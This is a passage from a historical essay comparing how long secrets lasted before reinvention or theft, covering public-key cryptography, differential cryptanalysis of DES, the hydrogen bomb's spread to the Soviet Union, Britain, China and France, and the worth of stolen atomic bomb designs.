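NSA director Bobby Inman said in a speech that his agency had also discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and then classified them. Campbell notes that nobody has verified this and thinks it would be even more remarkable if a third group had found the idea at about the same time.

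Another version puts the discovery in the 1960s. Bellovin (2004) describes a retirement event for Gus Simmons, an expert on nuclear weapons security at Sandia Labs. Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA, said there that the agency's invention of public-key cryptography grew out of NSAM-160, a 1962 presidential memorandum about locks on nuclear weapons. Simmons agreed, though five minutes earlier he had said that he learned about public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. The declassified parts of the memorandum do not mention the method.

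Arenth's memo makes the NSA's claim less likely. He was assessing the damage from the Stanford papers and had good reason to mention an earlier NSA discovery, yet he credited the logarithm-based method to Williamson. He might not have had access to the agency's most closely held work, though. If the NSA did have the idea in the early 1960s, the exclusive period would have lasted more than a decade instead of about five years, and reinvention would still have ended it.

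### Hidden for decades, exclusive for a few years

GCHQ announced its discovery in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The only real news was who had found public-key cryptography first, because GCHQ had long since lost exclusive knowledge of the three ideas.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in public | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | Spring 1975 | About 5 years |
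| Encryption using a product of two primes | November 1973 | By April 1977 | At most 3 years 5 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | 1974 or later | Mid-1976 | At most about 2½ years |

Ellis's 1970 proof showed GCHQ only that a method might exist. The agency could not send a message using public-key cryptography until November 1973. Diffie and Hellman had a practical method by the summer or autumn of 1976, so GCHQ's lead in usable technology was three years at most. A spy could have shortened it further by giving one of the agency's papers to the Soviet Union, and outsiders might never have learned of the leak.

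GCHQ gained very little from those years. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that the agency seriously considered his scheme and decided it was too expensive. Cocks thinks that decision was correct at the time. Williamson estimated that one exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes and produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought special hardware could make it much faster, but by 1976 he had come to doubt the whole theory because he couldn't prove that his method was secure.

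The first military device to use public-key cryptography was an American secure telephone, the STU-III. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, dates it to the mid-1980s, long after academics had explained the technology in public. So by the time computers were cheap enough to exploit GCHQ's secret, it was already public.

The intelligence agencies feared losing control of the subject. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler wrote that better commercial ciphers might make the agency's eavesdropping harder. He thought the most certain difficulty would come from the world's growing knowledge of cryptography, because others would keep finding ideas that only the agencies had known. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee unofficially told a professional engineering society that a talk by Hellman and his colleagues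 could violate export control laws. *New Directions* was already in print, so silencing academics would not have kept it secret.

### Differential cryptanalysis lasted longer

Intelligence agencies kept a different cryptographic idea secret for much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt data from cash machines. The US National Bureau of Standards, meanwhile, wanted a cipher for both government and business. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau invited submissions in 1973, received nothing suitable, and tried again in August 1974. IBM submitted its design, which became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons behind its design.

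Don Coppersmith, who worked on DES at IBM, explained the reasons for its design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). By 1974 his team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack". They built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American lead over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith doesn't say whether the NSA already knew the technique or learned it from IBM.

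The attack tracks how a difference between two messages passes through a cipher. DES mixes each message with a secret key over 16 rounds, partly by using tables that replace one string of binary digits with another. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a carefully chosen way. The same key digits combine with both messages, so they cancel out when he compares the two inputs to a table, and he can tell how the inputs differ without knowing the key. For a given input difference, some output differences are more common than others. In one DES table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a particular input difference produce the same output difference. The attacker links likely differences from round to round to predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. When a pair matches the prediction, he gets clues about the key.

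IBM's designers chose the tables and wiring so that any such chain would be extremely unlikely to hold through all the rounds. The best published attack of this kind on the full DES needed the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith reasonably called infeasible.

Because anyone could study DES, this was also a test of reverse engineering. In 1976 a group that included Hellman, Merkle and Diffie worked out several of the cipher's design rules but didn't discover the attack that explained them. Many people suspected that the government was hiding a deliberate weakness, but the rules it kept secret made the cipher stronger.

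Academics found the attack itself more than a decade later. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began investigating the technique that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir soon published papers too.

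The exclusive period was therefore about 14 years if it ended with the work of 1988, or 16 if it ended with Murphy's paper. Coppersmith did not acknowledge the technique until 20 years after IBM had it. Even 14 years is an upper limit, because the secrecy was meant to keep the attack from foreign intelligence agencies, and one of them might have found it sooner without being noticed.

### Why others found the same ideas

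People can look for cryptographic ideas without rare materials, a large laboratory or the government's permission. Ellis proved his theorem in bed, and Cocks used number theory that had been available for centuries. Because that mathematics was so old, its availability can't explain why two groups discovered public-key cryptography within about five years of each other.

The timing makes more sense if the need was new. Military communications had made key delivery a burden for GCHQ by the 1960s, and a few years later computer networks were creating the same problem for civilians, who could recognize it without knowing about GCHQ's work. Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* quotes Diffie and Hellman's argument that new applications called for ciphers that relied less on secure key delivery, and that advances in computer science might help provide them. The US government's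 public search for a standard cipher in 1973 and 1974 also showed that businesses and civilian agencies needed better cryptography.

Differential cryptanalysis lacked such an obvious prompt. Researchers attacking DES found little to encourage them, because its designers had already protected it against the technique. FEAL was a much easier target, and two of the people who rediscovered the attack found it while breaking versions of that cipher. This may explain much of the longer delay, although only a few people outside government worked on code-breaking in the 1970s, so the attack might have taken years to find anyway.

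The size of the open research community mattered less for public-key cryptography. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* describes the people who influenced and added to Diffie and Hellman's ideas as a few souls in a small community. Publication allowed strangers to join them. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme, while outsiders took ten months to get from the first conference paper to RSA. The outsiders' later computers and mathematics might explain some of the difference, but Ellis could consult only colleagues with clearance, while anyone who read the Stanford paper could try to solve its problem.

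Openness also gave the public researchers some knowledge that GCHQ lacked. Williamson wanted to know whether anyone could prove that a calculation was hard to reverse, and he knew academics were publishing on closely related questions. In his August 1976 note, he regretted lacking the background to understand one of their papers.

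## The hydrogen bomb: how five states reached one design idea

Testing a hydrogen bomb takes a national weapons programme, unlike testing a new cipher, but the idea behind the bomb can be stated in one sentence. Radiation from a fission explosion, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, compresses a separate stage in which light atoms fuse and release energy. The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of this in the United States in early 1951. By the end of 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France also had hydrogen bombs.

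Writers have suggested that most of these four had outside help. In several cases there is good evidence that information reached the country, but very little evidence that its scientists got the idea from that information.

### Why the discovery looked like luck

Teller had spent most of the 1940s on a different design, the Classical Super. In it, a fission bomb would heat part of the fusion fuel, and the burning would spread through the rest. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Within months, calculations by Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Enrico Fermi indicated that the fuel would be extremely hard to ignite and that the burning would probably die out.

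The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* dates Ulam's alternative, which relied on compression, to February 1951. Teller added the use of radiation, and the two men signed a secret report on 9 March. The United States tested the idea on 1 November 1952 in an explosion code-named Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war, wrote a secret history of the hydrogen bomb project in May 1952. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) drew on a partly declassified copy. Bethe thought the discovery came from a series of accidents, and that the failed calculations would have led nearly any scientist to give up. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

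If the design idea was as hard to find as Bethe believed, a similar Soviet bomb within a few years would be strong evidence of a leak. The earliest known Soviet record of the idea dates from January 1954, 20 months after he wrote. Either something had leaked or the idea was easier to find than he thought.

Bethe was also arguing his side of a dispute with Teller that spring over what Soviet spies had learned, which *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes. If the spies had learned something valuable, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who had resisted Teller's plans after the war might have squandered an American lead, but Oppenheimer had been right to doubt the early plans if they were worthless.

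### What Klaus Fuchs handed over

The spy at the centre of that dispute was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos. He attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946. The next month he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent for a design that used radiation implosion (compression by radiation) to help start fusion. He returned to Britain in June. By then, Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the American fission bomb.

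On 13 March 1948 Fuchs met a Soviet intelligence officer in London and gave him papers on the Super. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, writes that the papers described radiation implosion as part of the system for starting the reaction. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, displayed sketches of the patent at a conference near Moscow in 1996. Barkovsky said he had collected the papers himself, but Goncharov names Aleksandr Feklisov. Both accounts agree on the date and on the radiation idea, so this transfer counts as documented.

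A translation of the papers went to Stalin on 20 April. In response, the government had by 10 June ordered its weapons laboratory to study the hydrogen bomb and told the physicist Igor Tamm to form a second group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. But the papers assumed that burning would spread through the main body of fuel, an assumption that failed in 1950. Soviet leaders concluded from them that the Americans were making progress on a design that did not work.

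Fuchs could not have given the Soviet Union the Teller–Ulam idea of 1951, because nobody in the United States had thought of it yet. He gave it one ingredient, which was also in American files. Los Alamos took nearly five years to get from his patent to the Teller–Ulam report, and the Soviet project took nearly six years to get from his papers to its own version. Having the papers therefore did not make the Soviet project noticeably faster than Los Alamos.

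### Sakharov's layer cake

Few Soviet scientists saw the intelligence papers. Yakov Zel'dovich, who led the first theoretical group, had permission, but Tamm's group did not. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, a leader of the weapons laboratory, asked officials to show Tamm some stolen measurements of a fusion reaction. The officials refused to reveal intelligence material to "extra" people, but on 27 April they sent the numbers without naming the source. An American journal had published similar data 12 days earlier.

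Sakharov was therefore working without Fuchs's papers when he thought of a different bomb in the autumn of 1948. He called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry, because its fuel was in layers. Teller had proposed a similar design in 1946, and Goncharov credits Sakharov with finding it independently. In a report of January 1949, Sakharov also mentioned that an additional fission charge might compress the layers beforehand, which Goncharov calls the basic idea of a two-stage bomb. Sakharov had thus written down half of the American discovery two years before Ulam made his proposal, although he did not return to it for five years.

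The Soviet Union tested a Sloika on 12 August 1953. It released the energy of 400,000 tons of TNT, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, but ordinary explosives could not compress it enough for a much larger explosion. Wellerstein and Geist think this limitation led the designers to the idea of using a fission bomb for the compression, first through its shock wave and then, in a later version, through its radiation.

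In January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov wrote a short memo proposing to use a fission bomb to compress a Sloika. Soviet scientists came to call this Sakharov's "third idea". The Soviet Union tested it on 22 November 1955.

The Sloika in the memo, like the alabaster in the Saxon porcelain recipe, is evidence of independent invention. A team copying the American bomb would have had no reason to start with the Sloika. Wellerstein and Geist also found that Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs used the same principle even after developing their own, which would be strange if a spy had given them that principle.

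Their other argument is weaker. They think Russia's security services would have claimed credit for the bomb by now if they could, because doing so would have diminished Sakharov, who became a famous dissident. But Barkovsky claimed at least part of the credit in 1996, when he said Fuchs had delivered the idea of radiation implosion.

Zel'dovich is the main reason to doubt that the Soviet team reached the idea independently. He had permission to read Fuchs's papers, and he co-wrote the 1954 memo. He could have remembered a document about radiation when the team wanted something better than a shock wave, but no known record shows that he did. Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the project, recalled rumours that credited the idea to Zel'dovich, Sakharov, both, or someone else. Fuchs plausibly contributed to the third idea, but the claim that he gave away the hydrogen bomb is unsupported.

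Information may also have flowed from the Soviet Union to the United States. De Geer reports a story from Arnold Kramish, who provided American intelligence estimates on Soviet nuclear work. Shortly before the breakthrough of 1951, Kramish gave Ulam a report about Soviet experiments that compressed fusion material with magnetic fields. He believed that this report gave Ulam the idea of extreme compression. Hirsch and Mathews instead trace the idea to Ulam's work on making fission bombs more efficient. Kramish's story is plausible, but it rests on his belief about what influenced Ulam.

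### A document lost on a train, and an alleged spy

The American physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the new bomb on a train in January 1953, according to the American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*. Unlike Fuchs's papers, it was written after the discovery, and it disappeared a year before the Soviet memo, so scientists would have had time to study it. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, notes that the FBI never solved the case.

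The suggestion that the lost document gave Soviet scientists the design idea is unsupported. The loss is documented, but there is no evidence that the document reached the Soviet Union, and it could have been thrown away. If Soviet scientists had studied it, they would have known how American bombs worked, but they were still guessing after they had built their own.

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman make the bolder claim in their book *The Nuclear Express* that a spy at Los Alamos, whom nobody has publicly identified, gave Moscow the secret. Historians were intrigued but called the case sketchy, according to a report carried by the History News Network. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) repeated that assessment. Wellerstein and Geist, using newly released Soviet documents, found no sign that Soviet designers had inside knowledge of American designs.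 The allegation is unsupported, and Soviet work on the Sloika already explains everything that a spy would.

### What the fallout could reveal

Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the secret could have leaked through fallout, without a spy. The Mike test scattered debris around the world, and any country could collect some. Heavy atoms near the centre of such an explosion absorb neutrons and turn into heavier ones. Strong compression packs the neutrons more tightly, so the atoms absorb more of them. Scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. A skilled analyst might therefore infer from the mix of heavy atoms in the fallout that something had squeezed the fuel far harder than ordinary explosives could.

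Some American officials had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone Mike, and later testified that he was sure it had helped the Soviet Union. He had led a panel that examined debris from the first Soviet fission bomb in 1949 and learned much about its construction. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Mike's debris had probably led Soviet scientists to the right approach, but that he could not prove it. He thought that studying the fallout and building a bomb would take about three years, the time between Mike and the Soviet test.

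Debris can reveal a lot about a bomb, but recognising a design you already know is easier than deducing one you have never seen. In September 1953 a panel led by Bethe analysed fallout from the Sloika, estimated how much of the bomb's energy came from fusion, and concluded that it was not a Teller–Ulam bomb. The panel already knew the Teller–Ulam design. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argues that an analyst who did not know it would have needed a further clue besides signs of intense neutron exposure. Part of his evidence comes from a Chinese test in 1976.

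In May 1991 a Russian physics journal published a translation of the article by Hirsch and Mathews, in the hope that Soviet weapons scientists would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, after the authorities had relaxed some of the restrictions on what they could write. Khariton was an authoritative witness, having been scientific leader of the Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946 to 1992, but he also had a reputation to defend. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) had already rejected claims that spies rather than physicists deserved the credit for the first Soviet bomb.

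The Soviet memo came 14 months after Mike and 22 months before the Soviet test, which would fit either a slow analysis of fallout or an independent discovery. But Soviet scientists tested the Sloika nine months after Mike, then planned a much larger one, and some of them kept working on it into 1955. A laboratory that had already learned the design idea from fallout probably wouldn't have done this.

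The suggestion was a plausible explanation of the Soviet bomb in 1990, when the Soviet records were closed. Nothing in the records released since then supports it, and the designers' uncertainty about American bombs counts against it.

The American Mike test showed Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible, although they could not tell from the explosion alone which kind the Americans had built. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later without the test. That might be true even if Soviet scientists learned nothing from the debris, because the test's success made their work more urgent.

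### Britain: a better case for debris

Britain announced hydrogen bomb tests in May 1957. Newspapers reported the bomb of 31 May as the country's second hydrogen bomb, but *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, disputes whether it was one. The date of Britain's first hydrogen bomb is therefore less certain than the other states' dates.

Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British had got the idea from the fallout of a Soviet bomb, not an American one. The United States used to give Britain samples of Soviet debris for a second opinion. According to Bethe, the British told him in 1960 that debris from the Soviet test of November 1955 had shown them the importance of compression. If so, Britain reverse engineered a Soviet bomb from debris that the Americans had supplied.

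That would have left about 18 months to design and build a device for the first test in May 1957. It is also hard to reconcile with a letter Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower in January 1955, ten months before the Soviet test. Churchill said he and his experts were confident they had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He may have meant a cruder design, or he may have been boasting. Britain could also build on what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, where they worked until 1946.

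Bethe's story is plausible because he was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to invent it, but he was recalling a conversation from almost 30 years earlier. The British may also have used the debris to confirm an idea they already had.

### China: the fastest and least documented

China tested its first fission bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, less than three years later. No other country made the step so quickly. *Brainpower matters french h bomb* (2019), a blog post, credits the physicist Yu Min with the Chinese discovery of the design idea. The historical record in the West is much thinner for the Chinese bomb than for the Soviet or French one.

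When Hirsch and Mathews asked Bethe how China had developed its hydrogen bomb, he said it was a puzzle he couldn't solve. China's speed alone is poor evidence of a leak. Its scientists knew that three other countries had succeeded, and a programme that worked on fission and hydrogen bombs at once would also appear to move quickly from one to the other. With no specific evidence of outside help, reinvention is the best guess, but new documents could easily change that.

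In 1999 a committee of the US Congress reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American hydrogen bombs. China had already tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, thinks the details of the newer American weapons might interest a military strategist but did little to change the threat, since China already had hydrogen bombs on intercontinental missiles. If the committee was right, China might have worked out the basic idea for itself and stolen later refinements, so a count of secrets should list the two separately.

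### France: a discovery nobody trusted

France tested a fission bomb in February 1960, more than four years before China, but tested a hydrogen bomb over a year after China did. Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons research centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, co-wrote the fullest account, *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*. In it, Billaud and Journé (2008) blame much of the delay on the defence ministry, which they say wanted cheaper fission weapons for bombers and submarines and refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research.

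Lack of money was only part of the problem. By 1965 the scientists at Limeil knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used. They had American computers far more powerful than anything Teller had in the 1940s, and a rough idea of the weight and power of American bombs in Europe. But they didn't know which of their assumptions was wrong, and they still had not thought of separating the fission and fusion stages.

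The French also lacked the means to analyse other countries' fallout, which Billaud regretted. That makes debris an unlikely source for their discovery.

The breakthrough began when Joseph Crozier noticed an effect in a computer calculation that he could not explain. Bernard Lemaire realised that radiation was compressing the material. Their colleague Michel Carayol saw how to use this in a bomb and wrote a brief report in April 1967. Billaud and Journé support this account with the recollections of others who were there, including Lemaire and Jacques Bellot, who later led the first hydrogen bomb test.

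Most of Carayol's colleagues were unimpressed. Billaud admits that he found the design strange and did not react positively, which he greatly regrets. In early September about 20 scientists met to choose experiments for the following summer. They allotted one experiment to Carayol's design and two to a colleague's rival designs.

On 19 September the French military attaché in London, André Thoulouze, arrived in Paris with information from Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. It was short and technical, with no drawings or precise calculations. Paul Bonnet, the deputy head of French weapons research, immediately saw that it matched Carayol's report. Two days later the programme switched to Carayol's design.

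France tested the design successfully on 24 August and 8 September 1968. The scientists had also prepared a third device in case the British had misled them, but they never tested it.

Cook's hint is documented, though mainly by people on the French side. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that he acted with his government's approval. They think Britain wanted to bargain for entry to the European Common Market, which President de Gaulle opposed. The hint was a voluntary disclosure to one rival, so it does not count as theft.

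The hint came five months after Carayol's report, so it could not have been his source. Cook had remarked earlier that the French should look for something simpler, and Billaud had heard of a British physicist's interest in the first months of 1967. Even if Cook's remark reached Limeil before April, it was very vague. The more detailed message was useful mainly because Carayol had already done his work. Billaud writes that without that work, the French would have had trouble understanding the message and might have suspected a trick.

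Cook saved France time by telling its scientists which of their own ideas to pursue. France might well have succeeded in 1968 without him, since Carayol's design already had a place in that summer's tests. But the design would have been one of three competing experiments and received less attention, and a failure for an unrelated reason could have discredited it.

The French case weakens Bethe's argument that the discovery was a chain of accidents unlikely to be repeated. Sakharov and Zel'dovich reached the idea by asking how to compress a Sloika more, while Carayol reached it from an unexplained simulation result. Luck also played a part at Limeil, but different accidents could lead to the same idea, because anyone who studied fission explosions closely enough would eventually have to consider the effects of their radiation.

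### A journalist works it out

The United States kept treating the idea as secret long after rivals had it. In his 1976 history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, York said that one central technical fact remained secret and that he would not reveal it. Howard Morland, a young journalist and Vietnam veteran with little scientific training, decided to find it. He thought that secrecy discouraged citizens from challenging nuclear policy.

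Morland spent two years reading public sources, including children's encyclopedias. He interviewed former employees of the weapons laboratories and tried out his ideas on physicists who had no classified information. He then offered an article to *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. It alleged that he had probably received classified information. Even if he hadn't, it argued, the law treated sensitive facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment they existed, whatever their source. Morland's lawyers showed how he had pieced the idea together from unclassified material. During the case, the government embarrassed itself by accidentally releasing classified documents. It dropped the suit after a college newspaper printed a different account of the secret, and *The Progressive*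 published the article that November.

Morland's work is an imperfect example of independent reinvention. He knew that there was one missing idea, and former insiders could have steered him just by how they reacted. He also never had to build anything, and by the end of the case he had changed part of his explanation. Still, Wellerstein reasonably concludes that if one outsider could get this far, information could not have been the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb. A country also needed fission bombs, materials, practical know-how and a large scientific workforce. No new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel.

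That conclusion fits countries without nuclear weapons better than it fits France. In 1965 France had fission bombs, trained physicists and fast computers, and Billaud thought its main difficulty was conceptual. Lacking one idea, even one that can be stated in a sentence, can delay a state with those resources for years.

The American monopoly on this design idea lasted at most two years and ten months, from the report of March 1951 to the Soviet memo of January 1954. The idea officially remained secret for more than 28 years, until Morland's article appeared. The table shows how long after early 1951 each later state reached it.

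| State | Years after the American idea | Strongest evidence of outside help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Just under 3 to the first record; nearly 5 to the test | Fuchs's papers of 1948, which included radiation implosion (transfer documented, influence plausible) | Reinvention, possibly using one stolen ingredient |
| Britain | About 6 to the first announced test | Bethe's recollection that Soviet debris gave the British the idea (plausible) | Uncertain: reverse engineering, reinvention or both |
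| China | About 16 to the test | None known for the first bomb | Probably reinvention, on thin evidence |
| France | About 16 to Carayol's report; 17½ to the test | Cook's hint of September 1967 (documented) | Reinvention, which a British hint then confirmed |

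## The atomic bomb and the gas centrifuge: what stolen designs were worth

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a description of the American bomb in June 1945, a month before the United States tested it. He later passed on papers about the hydrogen bomb too, but rivals mostly worked out its central idea for themselves. The copied atomic bomb is the strongest case against the claim that technology secrets usually end through reinvention.

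Showing that the Soviet Union stole the design of the atomic bomb is much easier than judging how much the theft helped. Soviet scientists had a description of the bomb almost from the start and still needed four years to build one. The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, is a second case for judging the value of stolen designs, because some states stole centrifuge technology and others built centrifuges without stealing it.

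### Why Soviet managers chose to copy

According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Fuchs gave a courier in Santa Fe a package containing his attempt at a complete description of the bomb, including a detailed diagram. Later that year, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few colleagues he trusted received the material.

Khariton's team had already started on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer, because it had worked in the New Mexico test and at Nagasaki. Plutonium was scarce, and Stalin had given the project enormous priority, so a failed first test would have been a serious setback. The team returned to its own ideas afterwards, and in September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of Soviet design.

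Under the counting rules, this secret ended through theft. Fuchs gave the design away before anyone knew for certain that it worked, so the United States had it to itself only briefly. The American monopoly on actual bombs lasted just over four years.

### How much time the theft saved

The interval between the two Soviet tests suggests that the stolen design saved about two years. The true saving may be smaller, because building the copy took people and plutonium away from the Soviet design, or larger, because the team learned a lot from building the copy that would have helped with any bomb.

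General Groves, the head of the American project, thought the design would be worth much less. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade of the Japanese surrender, even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints that day. American industrialists had testified in 1945 about how long the Soviet Union would need to match their plants. One of them, Rafferty, estimated at least ten years for a uranium plant like the American one, including five for its most difficult component, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

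Groves was right that blueprints would leave most of the work undone, but the Soviet Union did that work in four years. He was wrong partly because he assumed that the Soviet Union would have to repeat the hardest part of the American effort. Rafferty's estimate was for a uranium enrichment plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in reactors, so its builders did not have to wait for such a plant.

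Khariton also played down the stolen papers, saying that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work and that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He had a reputation to protect, but it would have been prudent to check even a perfect description, because a spy could be mistaken or passing on false information.

The theft also gets credit for some things the Soviet Union learned without spies. The explosions of 1945 proved that atomic bombs worked. MacKenzie thinks this proof, together with fear of the West, explains why a modest Soviet research effort suddenly became a top national priority. The US government then published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that anyone could buy, which disclosed that both plutonium and enriched uranium were usable. The Soviet team therefore knew it could safely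 concentrate on plutonium at first, and Fuchs's papers added to that confidence. The Americans had paid for both routes at once because they could not be sure that either would succeed.

### What the papers left out

In a chapter on nuclear weapons first published in 1995, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, another sociologist of technology, argue that even a country with a detailed description of a bomb has to reinvent part of it, because some of the necessary knowledge is tacit. A spy can photocopy a diagram, but the country that receives it must develop the tacit knowledge again. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason to expect this to be easier the second time.

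When Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the new Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. The scientists had little experience of manufacturing, and in 1948 the laboratory had to bring in a senior mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, to run the engineering side. The participants considered their bomb very close to the American one, but not identical.

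Britain tried to copy the same bomb with much better sources. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946 and kept the written records, so the British wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs, on whom the Soviet copy also relied, was particularly useful to them. He remembered the work unusually well because he had been reporting it to Moscow, and he had also taken papers out of the laboratory.

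The British had to repeat most of the laborious work done at Los Alamos, which they had hoped the manual would spare them. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had only patchy knowledge of how to make the parts. In 1944 planners had expected to run all of Britain's atomic research, including work on reactors, with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team also gave up on making an exact copy. Its leader, William Penney, changed the central part of the design in 1950, partly because the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon, and the team changed the design again in 1951.

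China had less to work with than either of them. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak." The visitors shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but did it so poorly that the Chinese could still read them and found useful data. According to US officials, China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had already tested. One American official compared the design to a cake recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake at the first attempt, and Pakistan still took several years to master the technology.

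MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. Newcomers reportedly needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, even if they already knew the right physics. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. The designers had reasons to exaggerate, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks more dangerous if skills fade without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban agreed about how much such skill mattered. A more serious problem is that the interviewees had mostly worked on highly refined weapons, which leave less room for error than a first bomb.

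Dennis's practical conclusion for intelligence analysts, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, is that the need for this kind of skill delays a weapons programme because the skill takes time to acquire. Some governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would remove that delay by selling their experience abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, the feared exodus did not happen, so later programmes had to train most of their own people.

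### Was skill the bottleneck?

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show that bomb programmes after the first were not quick, which suggests that a stolen design did not make bomb-building easy.

| State | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Attempt to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes, from documents |
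| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, from documents and experience |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | None known |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union is a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, however. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos as well as written information, whereas no Soviet scientist had worked there. If missing skill had determined the pace, Britain should have finished faster, but it took a year longer. They attribute this partly to other British organisations' reluctance to release skilled staff and partly to Britain's smaller resources for making plutonium. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that money and political priority mattered more than experience.

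France took five years, as long as Britain, without any known attempt to copy a bomb, so these dates give little sign that copying saved much time. But France had the advantage of starting later, when more nuclear science was public, so the comparison doesn't prove that a copied design is worthless.

The main reason is probably that every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually a much larger job than designing the weapon. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were working on the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in 1945 than Canada generated during all of the Second World War. A Soviet team with a finished design in 1946 would still have had to wait for plutonium. In that situation, a stolen design saves money and worry but may not bring the first test forward at all.

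MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell from these histories how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start, and they decline to give an estimate.

The second American weapons laboratory, set up at Livermore, California, in September 1952, did have the material. It could draw on the American stockpile, and staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs, tested in the spring of 1953, both failed, and the first left its test tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. But it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a Los Alamos bomb, so its failures show how hard it was to design a new weapon and are much weaker evidence of how hard it was to copy an existing one.

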